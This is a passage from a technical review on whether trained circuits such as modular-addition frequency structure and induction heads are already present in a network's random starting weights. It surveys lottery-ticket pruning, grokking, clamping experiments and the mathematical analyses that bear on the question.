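This ring would appear for any of the 56 frequencies. We would therefore expect a rough circle in Michaud's plot if training amplified a frequency component of ordinary random strength. The circle would still be a partial signal at initialization, but only in the loose sense that every random embedding contains some component at every frequency.

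Two controls would help establish what the picture means. The first is to plot many fresh random embeddings along the same trained axes, which the appendix presenting the picture does not do. These embeddings should show no circle, and if the network's own starting embedding is clearly more circular than they are, the final circle did grow from structure present at the start. The second is to measure, in the same starting embedding, the traces of the frequencies that training discarded. If the frequencies it kept were no stronger, there was nothing special about the circle that training kept. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) makes this kind of comparison and finds that frequencies with a stronger initial signal survive more often.

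Even a genuine circle in the embedding would provide only step 1 of the algorithm. The untrained network would still have to multiply the right waves and use the result to find the sum.

### An algorithm hidden at memorization

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) includes the kind of control that Michaud's picture lacks. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and were trained with p = 97, again on 30 percent of the pairs. Each neuron has one list of weights for the values of a, another for the values of b and a third for the possible answers. After training, nearly every neuron had the same dominant frequency in all three of its lists. The input weights were close to square waves, which switch between two values, rather than the smooth waves that Nanda and his colleagues found in transformers.

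A wave also has a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. If the two input waves have phases φₐ and φ_b, their product contains a wave in a + b with phase φₐ + φ_b. The output wave needs the same phase for the contributions of different neurons to add up at the right answer. Swaroop found that trained neurons followed this rule almost exactly.

Swaroop then went back to the checkpoint at which each network first got 99 percent of its training pairs right, when it still got essentially none of the test pairs right. Swaroop read off each neuron's dominant frequency and three phases, then replaced the actual weights with perfect, equally strong waves that had those frequencies and phases. The rebuilt networks answered 85 percent of the test pairs correctly, averaged over 15 seeds. The same procedure applied to random weights got about 1 in 97 right, which is chance, so the perfect waves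 can't have produced the result by themselves.

This revises the timing in the three-phase account. Much of the circuit's plan can be in place by the end of memorization, at least in these networks, and circuit formation then consists largely of strengthening and sharpening it. However, much of the rebuilt networks' accuracy in Swaroop's test came from giving the neurons equal strengths and removing their biases (a bias is a constant added to a neuron's input). When the rebuilt networks kept the strengths and biases from training, their accuracy at this checkpoint was only 37 to 63 percent, depending on how many training labels were wrong, compared with 68 to 85 percent with both changes.

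Poor test accuracy does not prove that a network lacks the algorithm. When Swaroop randomized 30 percent of the training labels, the networks never learned to generalize and ended with a test accuracy of 0.4 percent. The same networks reached 95.8 percent when they were rebuilt from their final frequencies and phases.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm "that was already there", meaning at the end of memorization, after training has changed the weights a great deal. The control with random weights suggests that the algorithm was not there before training, even in a form that this generous procedure could extract. With p = 97 there are 48 frequencies, so the three dominant frequencies agree in only about one in 2,300 random neurons, and most untrained networks of 256 neurons would contain no match. After training, the three frequencies agreed in 96 percent of the neurons.

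Training must therefore have changed the dominant frequency in at least one list of weights for nearly every neuron. The random lists also contain weaker waves at all the other frequencies, and training could have strengthened one of these. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a competition between frequencies within each neuron, in which the random starting weights help determine which frequency becomes dominant.

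## Pruning and rewinding experiments

Checkpoints show which structures a network contains at each stage of training, but not which of its starting weights it needed to build them. Pruning experiments address this question by deleting most of a network's weights, resetting the rest to earlier values and training again. If the smaller network learns as well as the full one, the remaining weights were enough. But researchers choose which weights to keep by examining the trained network, so their choice may give the smaller network information that was only available after training.

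### Iterative pruning and the reinitialization control

Most of these experiments use iterative magnitude pruning, the method that produced the original winning tickets. In each round, researchers train the network fully, delete the 20 percent of remaining weights closest to zero, and reset the others to their values after k steps of training. The original experiments used k = 0, which resets the weights to their initial values. After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, which is 21 percent after seven rounds and 3.5 percent after fifteen. Frankle and Carbin also found tickets by doing all the pruning in a single round, but the iterative tickets learned faster and stayed accurate at smaller sizes.

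In the digit network, the control with the same mask but new random weights fell further behind the ticket as more weights were pruned. As pruning reduced the network to about 21 percent of its weights, the tickets learned faster and the controls learned more slowly. In two of the three small networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, however, accuracy at first held steady or even improved with pruning when the weights were redrawn, so the mask seems to have been useful without its original weights at moderate levels of pruning.

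Later replications also gave mixed results. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 network pruned to 10 percent of its weights reached 83.7 percent accuracy when trained from its original starting weights and 80.9 percent from new ones, compared with 84.9 percent for the full network. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) studies networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight. The original tickets performed best throughout, but in two standard image networks, redrawing the weights and shuffling the mask within each layer gave comparable accuracy.

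The control shows that the original weights work well with the mask, but it doesn't show that such weights are rare, because pruning repeatedly finds tickets in different random initializations.

### Why large networks need a later starting point

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested pruned networks of several sizes in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent and the point in training at which each became stable, a property explained below.

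| Network and images | Full network | Pruned, original starting weights | Pruned, new random weights | Pruned network stable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 0.8% of training |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 1.6% of training |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 5.5% of training |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 3.5% of training |

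Only the small digit network had a winning ticket in these standard settings. In the others, the original starting weights were little or no better than new ones. But when Frankle and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their values from slightly later in training, which is called rewinding, the pruned networks matched the full ones. They stopped calling these networks winning tickets because the weights were no longer random. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that iterative pruning of deeper models still needs rewinding. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that the same approach produced the tickets found in transformers.

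To explain the difference, Frankle and colleagues measured how much the outcome depends on the random order of the training examples. They took a network's weights at step k, made two copies, and trained the copies on the same data in different orders (with different random alterations to the images), which gave final weights W₁ and W₂. Then they measured the error of the blends

(1 − α)W₁ + αW₂, for α from 0 to 1.

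The network is stable at step k if the error along this line rises by less than two percentage points above the average of its two ends. This means both copies have reached the same low-error region. When the copies started from the initial weights, blends of the two did no better than random guessing in the larger networks, although each copy worked well by itself. ResNet-20 became stable after 3 percent of training and ResNet-50 after 20 percent. Their pruned versions became stable sooner. At the high levels of pruning in the table, these versions matched the full network only when they were stable.

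The starting weights of a large network therefore don't determine which solution it reaches. A mask taken from one run may be useless in the next if the new run ends in a different region, where the deleted weights are needed. After some training, further runs from that point end in the same region, so a mask made for that region works. VGG-16 needs 1,000 steps to get there, which is fewer than three passes through its training images, but ResNet-50 needs five passes through more than a million photographs, long enough to learn something substantial.

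Early training may supply parts of the final circuits, or it may only commit the network to one of several possible arrangements. A variant of the VGG-16 experiment favours the second possibility. When Frankle and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 30,000 steps, the pruned network reached 93.2 percent accuracy from its original starting weights, compared with 93.4 percent for the full network. Random starting weights were evidently good enough in this case, as long as the early steps did not carry the network off course. No such result is available for their ImageNet networks.

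Studies of weight signs help show what early training settles. Zhou and colleagues found that a ticket with redrawn weights could still train well if each weight kept its original sign, which suggested that the starting signs were essential. However, *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) reports that in a ResNet-50 pruned by 90 percent, the signs at initialization matched the final ones at close to the rate expected by chance. Signs learned during training were also much more useful to a new sparse network than learned magnitudes. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) reports that a network can train well from almost any random start, given a mask with trained signs and the trained settings of the normalization layers. In these larger networks, the useful signs therefore come mostly from training, and the exact starting magnitudes hardly matter.

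### What the mask encodes

Masks contain information that is not available from the early weights. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, point out that deleting the smallest weights at the rewinding point, instead of at the end of training, gives a less accurate network. They explain this geometrically. A mask restricts the network to the weight settings in which every deleted weight is zero. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, finishes training at (1, 0.1), in a low-error region that extends 0.2 in every direction from that point. Deleting b restricts the network to the line b = 0, which passes through the region, while deleting a restricts it to the line a = 0, which does not. The finished weights are therefore needed to tell which weight can be deleted while keeping the network in the low-error region.

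Paul and colleagues tested this idea on image networks by averaging the weights of solutions from successive rounds of pruning in varying proportions. At high levels of pruning, the error stayed low along the line between two solutions if and only if both matched the full network's accuracy. So each successful round returned to the region the previous round had found. Training ended in the same region even when the researchers moved the rewound weights in a random direction, by as much as the next round of pruning would have moved them, so returning there did not require precise starting values.

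The geometry also explains why pruning has to proceed in rounds. Let D be the number of weights still present, R the distance that a round of deletion moves the trained weights, and rᵢ the extent of the low-error region in direction i. If the deleted weights were a random selection, the largest fraction that could safely go would be roughly

f = (1/D) Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²).

A direction in which the error barely changes adds almost 1 to the sum, and a steep direction adds almost 0. The region gets steeper as the network shrinks, so the fraction of weights that can be safely deleted falls. Deleting the smallest weights does slightly better than the formula's limit, because those weights tend to lie in flat directions. Retraining then produces a new set of small weights to delete.

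Paul and colleagues sometimes found a barrier between the solutions of the full network and the sparsest successful network. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) attribute such barriers to blending, which makes neurons' activity less variable. After they corrected for this, the full and sparse solutions were in the same region. A successful ticket therefore largely relearns the solution that its mask came from.

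Adnan and colleagues also reinterpret the reinitialization control. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes, so one network might detect fur with neuron 5 and another with neuron 12. A mask from the first network keeps the connections neuron 5 uses to detect fur, but it may cut the ones neuron 12 uses in the second. To correct for this, they trained two full networks from different random starts, matched their neurons by activity, and rearranged the first network's mask accordingly. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the rearranged mask worked better in the second network than the original mask, especially at high levels of pruning.

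A mask can fail with new weights because it assigns roles to the wrong neurons, even if the new weights are just as good as the old ones. This weakens the idea that tickets depend on exceptional starting weights, but starting weights may still matter, since something in each run decides which neuron gets which role. The matching procedure also relied on the second network's neurons after training. Neither the original ticket nor the rearranged mask worked well on ResNet-20 without rewinding.

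### Masks from before and after grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it can generalize, which allows a sharper test. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained a network with 48 hidden neurons on modular addition with p = 67. Every 2,000 epochs, they derived a mask that deleted the smallest 60 percent of the weights. They then applied each mask to the starting weights and trained again.

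Networks given masks from before about epoch 25,000 did not fully generalize, and their performance tracked how well the original network was generalizing when the mask was taken. With later masks, networks reached perfect test accuracy, and test accuracy rose almost as soon as training accuracy. All these networks had the same starting weights, so the difference came from the masks, and therefore from what training had done by the time each mask was taken.

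Minegishi and colleagues tested whether the ticket generalized sooner because its total weights started smaller or because it was sparse. For the first explanation, they scaled down all the weights of a full network to match the ticket's, once by the sum of absolute values and once by the square root of the sum of squares. Both versions generalized much later than the ticket. For the second, they deleted the same share of weights at random or with three methods that choose a mask before training. These networks did worse than the full one, so sparsity was not the explanation either. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the mask from the effect of the starting weights, as keeping the mask and redrawing the weights would.

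The structure of the final solution was not visible at the start. In the full network, each neuron's input weights looked random at steps 0 and 2,000 but formed clear waves by step 30,000. The ticket's weights formed waves by step 2,000. Its mask was also periodic, because the weights in a wave are smallest where it crosses zero, and deleting them leaves gaps at regular intervals. The mask therefore gave the ticket part of the final structure. With 81 percent of its weights deleted, the ticket generalized even without weight decay, which suggests that weight decay had been needed mainly to find the structure.

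To see when the structure changed, the researchers compared masks taken 2,000 epochs apart. They divided the number of weights that both masks keep by the number that at least one keeps, then subtracted the result from one. This difference peaked when test accuracy was rising fastest. The result seems to conflict with Swaroop's finding that much of the plan for modular addition is in place by the end of memorization, but the two studies used different networks and methods. Swaroop read off weak waves and strengthened them, whereas a mask that keeps the largest weights can miss a weak wave among the larger weights that store memorized answers.

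In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) traced a finished subnetwork back through training without resetting it. Their networks had 1,000 hidden neurons and learned the hidden-positions task described earlier, with 40 values per input, three of which determined the label. After the networks grokked, the researchers removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest input weights, for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Six neurons remained in three runs and eight in the other two. Three values have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons could each recognize one. Merrill and colleagues also construct a solution with six neurons.

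Until shortly before grokking, these few neurons had about the same average weight size as a randomly chosen group, so they didn't start with unusually large weights. Then their weights grew rapidly while those of most other neurons shrank, and these few came to account for all of the network's predictions. They could still have started with slightly better weights on the three relevant positions, because a neuron's total weight size doesn't show how its weights are distributed over the inputs.

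Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, used a finer measurement and did find a trace of the finished patterns in the starting weights. Their small networks had to detect whether all four variables in any of several groups were true. In a trained network, a neuron that contributes evidence for a group has positive effective weights on all four of the group's variables, while one that contributes evidence against it has one positive weight and three negative ones. The researchers counted how many neuron-group pairings started with at most one weight that was wrong or too weak. In the full network, 39 percent of all pairings met this standard, compared with 59 percent of those that later acquired a finished pattern. Some of the gap may come from the mix of patterns, since the pattern with three negative weights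 has four versions and is easier to approach by chance.

A ticket had the same overall share of near-patterns as a random mask. But among the pairings that later acquired a finished pattern, 69 percent of the ticket's had started close, compared with 55 percent of the random mask's. Rewinding to epoch 10 instead of the start raised the ticket's figure to 79 percent. Bebchuk and Shavit distinguish this partial signal at initialization from a finished circuit. Many near-patterns never became finished patterns during training, especially in neurons that had several, and sometimes the pattern formed in another neuron instead.

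### Recent tests in transformers

In transformers, a ticket may be useful mostly because it determines where attention goes. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) divides a transferable ticket into a routing part, which directs attention, and a representation part. The researchers supplied only the routing to a one-layer, single-head transformer by adding a loss term that pulled attention toward the right pattern. On a modular arithmetic task, this worked at least as well as transferring the whole ticket. The network could therefore get the main benefit of a ticket without inheriting any particular set of weights.

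Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, tested the induction circuit more directly. They trained a simplified transformer with two attention layers to recall which token had followed another earlier in the sequence. They found that learning was concentrated in four directions in weight space. Three make up an induction circuit: one for the previous-token head, one for the induction head's search, and one for predicting the token it retrieves. The fourth supports a competing mechanism that ignores the context and predicts a memorized partner of the current token. When the researchers removed all components of the weights outside these four directions after every training step, the model learned in much the same way as an unrestricted one.

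Musat and colleagues conclude that the induction head is a winning ticket. Unlike Frankle and Carbin, who found tickets by pruning, they derived theirs from the task, as four directions that are each a pattern across a whole weight matrix. Random starting weights usually have a small component along each direction, so the experiment shows that training can build the circuit from these components alone. It does not show that the circuit depends on their initial values. Testing that would require erasing the four components, keeping everything else, and checking whether the circuit still forms at the usual point in training.

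## Interventions on training

In an intervention, an experimenter changes one thing about a training run and compares the result with an unchanged run. For example, an experimenter could erase part of a circuit from the starting weights. In most existing experiments, researchers instead give the network part of a circuit ready-made and measure how quickly the rest forms.

Intervening on training can show whether one head's development depends on another's. If researchers make one head work perfectly from the first step and the other then forms much sooner than usual, the second head's development must depend on the first. Checkpoints alone can't show this, because two heads that improve together may depend on each other or on something else that changed at the same time. Deleting a head from the finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, as *Understanding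 AI from the Inside* points out.

### Supplying parts of an induction circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each on a task that calls for an induction circuit. Each input contains an image of a handwritten character, its label, a second character, its label, and then one of the two characters again. The model must give the repeated character's label, so for "A 0 B 1 A" the answer is 0. The researchers assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so memorizing them didn't help. They used 50 characters and five labels, which allow 78,400 training sequences.

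At first the model learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence, so it was right half the time. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

*Clamping* fixes chosen activations throughout training. For example, it can force a first-layer head to attend only to the previous item while gradient descent trains the other weights as usual. A progress measure is less informative, even if it fills in the rest of the circuit at each checkpoint before measuring the loss, because the part it tracks still developed in a network whose other parts were weak. The measure can therefore show a plateau and a jump for a part that would have learned smoothly if the rest of the circuit had been working during training.

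Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into three subcircuits. The *previous-token* subcircuit is everything the first-layer head does, both attending and copying. The second-layer head performs the other two, *matching*, which finds the right label, and *copying*, which passes it to the output.

They supplied different parts to a version of the model with one active second-layer head.

| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | What happened to the loss |
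|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous item only | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| Previous-token subcircuit | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
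| Previous-token and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

A clear phase change therefore required at least two unfinished subcircuits. Adding a third number to the two-number model gives the same pattern. Let the output be abc and the loss ½(1 − abc)², so that a′ = bc(1 − abc), and likewise for b and c. If all three start at 0.01, abc reaches ½ at about t = 99. Holding c at 1 from the start reduces the time to 4.6, and holding both b and c at 1 reduces it to 0.7 and removes the plateau.

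When Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token subcircuit, they also kept its output separate from the other information at each position. This made the remaining task somewhat easier, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. But another experiment supports the division into subcircuits. Adding either more characters or more labels delayed the whole circuit, but more characters slowed the learning of matching and not of copying, while more labels did the reverse.

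Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tested the role of missing parts by training networks on some parts of a circuit before requiring the rest. A five-part circuit with three parts missing took only 1.19 to 1.37 times as long to form as a three-part circuit with all three missing, so the wait depended mainly on the number of missing parts, not on the circuit's size. Dong designed the task so that an incomplete circuit gave no benefit, and in one version each additional missing part multiplied the wait by almost six. Dong estimates that this multiplier is only about 1.26 for real language models, which suggests that their training is not a blind search for the right combination of parts.

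### What a partly working component does

Singh and colleagues also clamped one head to an imperfect matching pattern. The loss declined smoothly when the pattern was strong and more slowly as they weakened it. At zero strength, the usual phase change returned as the other heads learned the task. This is causal evidence for the earlier argument that a long plateau counts against a substantial, usable part of the circuit being present at initialization, though not against a faint trace.

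The loss again declined smoothly when the head was forced to attend only to the *wrong* label. The network learned to take both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one. A component can therefore help training even if it does the opposite of what the final circuit would normally need.

Before settling on clamping activations, Singh and colleagues installed the finished first layer of a trained network and trained only the second layer. They used first layers from three networks that had all learned the task from different starting weights. The second layer learned much faster when the first layer came from a network that had started with the same weights as the second layer's network.

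A likely reason is that a first layer can write the same information in many directions of activation space, and a second layer with random weights reads some of them better than others. In the original run, the first layer received its gradients through the second layer's weights, so it probably learned to write in directions the second layer could already read. The starting weights would then influence how information passes between the two layers without containing anything specific to induction.

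### Spare heads and shared connections

All eight second-layer heads in the full model behaved like induction heads to some degree. The strongest could do the task alone with 98 percent accuracy, and the other seven together did about as well. Deleting any one of those seven made almost no difference, so an experimenter who deleted heads one at a time would have concluded that most of them did nothing, even though one of the seven reached 75 percent by itself.

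To find out whether the spare heads mattered during training, Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same starting weights eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only active one. All eight versions learned the task almost perfectly, so if the starting weights contained a seed for induction, every head had one that was good enough. The full model learned sooner, as if having more heads gave it more chances to start the same process.

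When trained alone, the heads learned at different speeds, and the fastest also became the strongest in the full model. A similar relationship mostly held across five sets of starting weights, and changing the order of the training data made little or no difference. However, the second-strongest head in the full model was the third slowest alone, so a head's own starting weights don't fully determine its success. Its progress also depends on what the other heads have already learned.

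Connections between the layers were redundant too. The first layer contained three previous-token heads, and deleting them one at a time suggested that only one mattered. Singh and colleagues then kept one head in each layer, while preserving the information that the second-layer head would copy. The strongest induction head performed better than chance with any of the three previous-token heads, and reached 90 percent with the best one. That previous-token head also worked with two other induction heads.

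This many-to-many wiring makes the original puzzle less severe, because a previous-token head can get a useful gradient from several later heads, so no particular pair needs compatible starting weights. The other five first-layer heads contributed too, mainly to copying. Deleting all five while leaving the second layer's attention unchanged reduced accuracy to 34 percent.

### Building the previous-token step into the model

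The researchers behind *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* supplied the previous-token step by changing the transformer's architecture. An attention head compares a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at each earlier one. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of the usual key and the one before it:

k′ⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the usual key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. In "red cup blue jug red", the key at "cup" now contains some of the key for "red". A head at the final "red" can therefore attend to "cup" by matching its own token, without using an earlier layer.

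With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that they otherwise never acquire, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual. The one-layer result shows that what those models had lacked was access to the previous token, rather than depth as such. The evidence is weaker for large models, as the paper acknowledges, because induction may be only one of several mechanisms behind their in-context learning.

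This is compatible with Singh and colleagues' finding that supplying attention to the previous item barely affected the phase change. A head that attends to the right place must still copy the information, and a later head must learn to read it. Smeared keys supply the attention, copying and reading together, so their effect is closer to supplying the whole previous-token subcircuit, though a head that uses them must still learn to match and copy.

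### Changing the training text

An abrupt improvement could also come from the data, if the model happened to read some unusually instructive text just before it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this on Pythia language models with 14 to 160 million weights. They estimated how much each training sample z strengthened an induction head:

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

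L(z) is the loss on the sample, f measures how well the head does induction, and both gradients are with respect to the head's own weights. The matrix H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The formula estimates how f would change if the sample had slightly more weight in training.

The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and strings of nonsense. Removing up to 10 percent of the samples, chosen for their high influence, delayed or weakened the heads, while repeating such samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength in either case.

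The induction score jumped, but influential samples were spread evenly over training. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the induction heads were emerging, with influential samples from earlier or later stages. Replacements from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 and 1,900 to 2,000 all worked better than random ones. Induction scores also kept rising considerably when the researchers ignored a random 95 percent of the samples in the window.

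The last result is less surprising than it looks, because about 51 of Pythia's 1,024 sequences per step remained, totaling more than 100,000 tokens. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that a few special documents trigger the phase change. Chen and colleagues describe the process as a steady accumulation that reaches a threshold. The two-number model offers a simpler explanation, in which the data push in the same direction throughout but have more effect as the parts grow. The swaps began after about 2.9 billion tokens, so they can't show what started this growth.

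Removing the benefit of copying has a much stronger effect. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed how much certain tokens, mostly those that completed a repeated pair, counted in the training loss of a language model with 3 million parameters. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while counting them two or four times made the heads form earlier and become stronger. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, so their development seems to depend partly on induction, although they also have other uses in ordinary text.

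Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar experiment on a model with 1 billion weights. They ignored the loss on every token the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier repeated pair, which was 31.7 percent of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model's accuracy on repeated random text was 13.3 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for ordinary training. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave 93.5 percent, so the drop was not caused simply by training on the loss from fewer tokens.

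### Testing whether the missing part was faint or absent

All these experiments change the conditions under which a circuit forms, but they don't establish whether training built the circuit or uncovered it. Clamping shows that the other parts benefit when one part is already fully formed, but it overwrites that part's starting value, so it can't show whether that value mattered. In the three-number model, for example, holding c at 1 gives the same curve whether c would otherwise have started at 0.01 or at zero.

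To look for a faint signal directly, Şahin and colleagues took the output that an early layer containing a previous-token head produced after 5,000 steps of training, and inserted it into the same model at initialization. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads with the highest scores after the insertion were also among the five strongest at the end of training. In a model with 128 heads, this overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the starting weights probably helped determine which heads would do induction.

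This is a partial signal at initialization, but the test favors finding one because the early layer had trained alongside those same later heads. It may have learned to write information in a form that suited their starting weights, as in Singh and colleagues' experiment with finished first layers. Inserting the early layer of a model with different starting weights would help show whether the later heads' tendency to match depends on this adaptation. If the same heads still responded most, it would not.

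The erasure test described earlier would show whether the signal is necessary, and the directions that Musat and colleagues identified in their simplified transformer suggest how to do this. Let W be a matrix of starting weights and D a matrix that represents one direction, such as attending to the previous position, scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. The amount of D in W is

c = Σᵢⱼ WᵢⱼDᵢⱼ,

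and W − cD is the same matrix without it. The experimenter would make this change in every head, so that another head could not supply the missing component, and keep the data and all other weights the same. A control run would remove an equally large component in a random direction, so that the experimenter could compare when and in which heads the circuit forms.

Such an experiment would need many runs, because the remaining parts can quickly rebuild what the experimenter removed. In the two-number model, setting one of two equal seeds to zero delays the circuit by only about 15 percent. Aoyama and colleagues found that ordinary variation between training runs with different random seeds can be just as large. The delay should be easier to detect with three parts, where erasing one seed increases the waiting time from 99 to about 156.

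No published study appears to have done exactly this for the induction circuit, but a few come close. In a 160-million-parameter model, Şahin and colleagues gave new random weights to any head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. The model then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual, so the original starting weights of the reset heads were not essential. However, the rest of the network had already trained, so the new heads probably had working previous-token heads to build on, unlike heads at the start of training.

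Dong found a case where training made the circuit harder to form. A network trained for long enough on text without the relevant repetition could no longer learn the missing capability. Resetting only the query and key weights restored the ability in all six runs, whereas resetting the value weights, which determine what a head copies, never did. Untrained attention weights thus have some advantage over heavily trained ones, but this may be simply because they have not yet been adapted to another task.

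The simplified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* forms the circuit from all-zero weights. This is stronger evidence that no random seed is necessary, although the model's even attention at the start may already be a useful signal.

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* changed the strength of one frequency in the starting embedding of a modular addition network, left the other frequencies alone, and trained the network again. The frequency nearly always survived training if it began much stronger than average and rarely did if it began much weaker. The lottery explanation predicts this effect, though other frequencies could still supply the same kind of computation when one began weak.

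In a more extreme version, the researchers kept two strong frequencies in the embedding and reduced all the others to a signal of 10⁻⁶. The strongest frequency always survived, but training sometimes also revived one of the nearly erased ones. Evidently, a frequency can join the final circuit after starting with almost no trace in the embedding. But the later layers still had their random starting weights, which may have contained traces of the same frequency, so a complete test would have to erase it there too.

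## Mathematical analyses of the first training signal

In a simplified model, theorists can remove every trace of a circuit from the starting weights and calculate what gradient descent does next. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* does this for the induction circuit by setting all the weights to zero, so that no head starts closer to the circuit by chance. Training still built the circuit, and the paper's equations show which part grows first and how long each part takes.

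### A model small enough to solve

The model reads N pairs, each an item followed by its label, then sees one of the items again and must give its label. With N = 3, the input might be "red cup blue jug green hat green", and the answer would be "hat". Every item and label is a fresh random vector of D numbers, so memorizing pairs doesn't help. Each item also carries a random position vector, and its label carries a rearranged version of that vector. The rearrangement is fixed, so a head can learn it and use it to get from a label to its item.

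The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an output matrix. In each head, a single matrix replaces the query and key matrices. The heads have no value matrices, so each passes on an exact average of what it attends to. Each layer appends its result to the existing vector instead of adding it, which keeps the signals separate.

The three matrices contain 28D² weights, or 7,168 if D = 16, but training moves them in only 19 directions. The proof relies on a symmetry. The random vectors have no preferred direction, so rotating all the items and labels together gives equally likely data, and the average gradient over all possible inputs can't have a preferred direction either. If G is the part of the gradient that links item vectors to item vectors, then

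E G Eᵀ = G for every rotation or reflection E.

If E flips the sign of one coordinate, every off-diagonal entry of G that involves this coordinate changes sign, so those entries must be zero. If E swaps two coordinates, the two corresponding diagonal entries also swap, so they must be equal. G is therefore a single number times the identity matrix, and it can only change how sensitive the model is to whether two items are the same. Similar arguments leave two numbers in each block that links positions to positions, and none in the blocks that link items to positions. That makes 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output matrix. All-zero weights fit this pattern and every gradient preserves it, so weights that start at zero keep the pattern throughout training.

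In the experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the repeated item attend to a label that carries a trace of the same item.
- γ passes whatever the second head retrieves to the output.

Together they form an induction circuit. When the researchers trained only these three, the circuit formed in much the same way and slightly sooner, so it can form without the other 16.

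### The average contains the answer

If all the attention scores are zero, a head attends evenly. At the final item, the second head averages the 2N vectors before it, and the right label makes up 1/(2N) of that average. The model's output is γ times the average. If all the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the squared error is

1 − γ/N + γ²/(2N).

This falls as soon as γ rises above zero and is lowest at γ = 1. Copying the whole context indiscriminately is slightly better than giving no answer, so γ has a nonzero gradient from the first step.

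Once γ has grown, it matters where the second head attends. The first head, which is the evenly attending head that Nanda suggested as a seed, leaves an average of the earlier vectors at each position. In "red cup blue jug green hat green", the average at "hat" is one-fifth "green", and no earlier position has any trace of "green" (in this model, a position can't attend to itself). A second head that searches for "green" would therefore attend slightly more to "hat". The gradient for β is weak because the trace is only about 1/(2N) of the average and the right label starts with only about 1/(2N) of the second head's attention. Finally, α has a useful gradient only when β is already using the traces that α would sharpen.

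For a long context, the exact equations reduce early in training to

γ′ ≈ (1 − γ)/N,  β′ ≈ γe^α/(2N²)  and  α′ ≈ βγe^α/(2N²).

The researchers count a part as emerged when its value passes ½. They proved that γ emerges first, in time proportional to N, then β and finally α, both in time proportional to N². With a learning rate of 1, solving the approximate equations gives the following times.

| Part | Role | Time to pass ½ | If N = 100 |
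|---|---|---|---|
| γ | Output of the retrieved label | about 0.7N | 70 |
| β | Matching in the second layer | about N² | 9,700 |
| α | Attention to the previous item | about 1.7N² | 17,000 |

The circuit barely works even at the last of these times, when α = ½ and a label gives its own item only 1.65 times as much attention as any other position. But α and β are now speeding up each other's growth, and the approximate equations predict the sudden improvement at about 2.5N² steps, or 25,000 for N = 100.

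The two-number model stays at (0, 0) because each number's gradient is zero when the other number is zero. Here γ has a gradient even when α and β are zero, because uniform attention already gives it something to copy. This depends on the model having no value matrices. If the heads had value matrices that also started at zero, they would output nothing, so γ would have no gradient, and the value matrices would have none either because γ would be zero. Ordinary networks need nonzero starting weights to let information through, but those weights don't have to resemble any part of an induction circuit.

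The untrained model therefore has a partial signal. This signal comes from the design of attention and the order of the text, so every network of this kind has it, not just those with favorable random initial weights.

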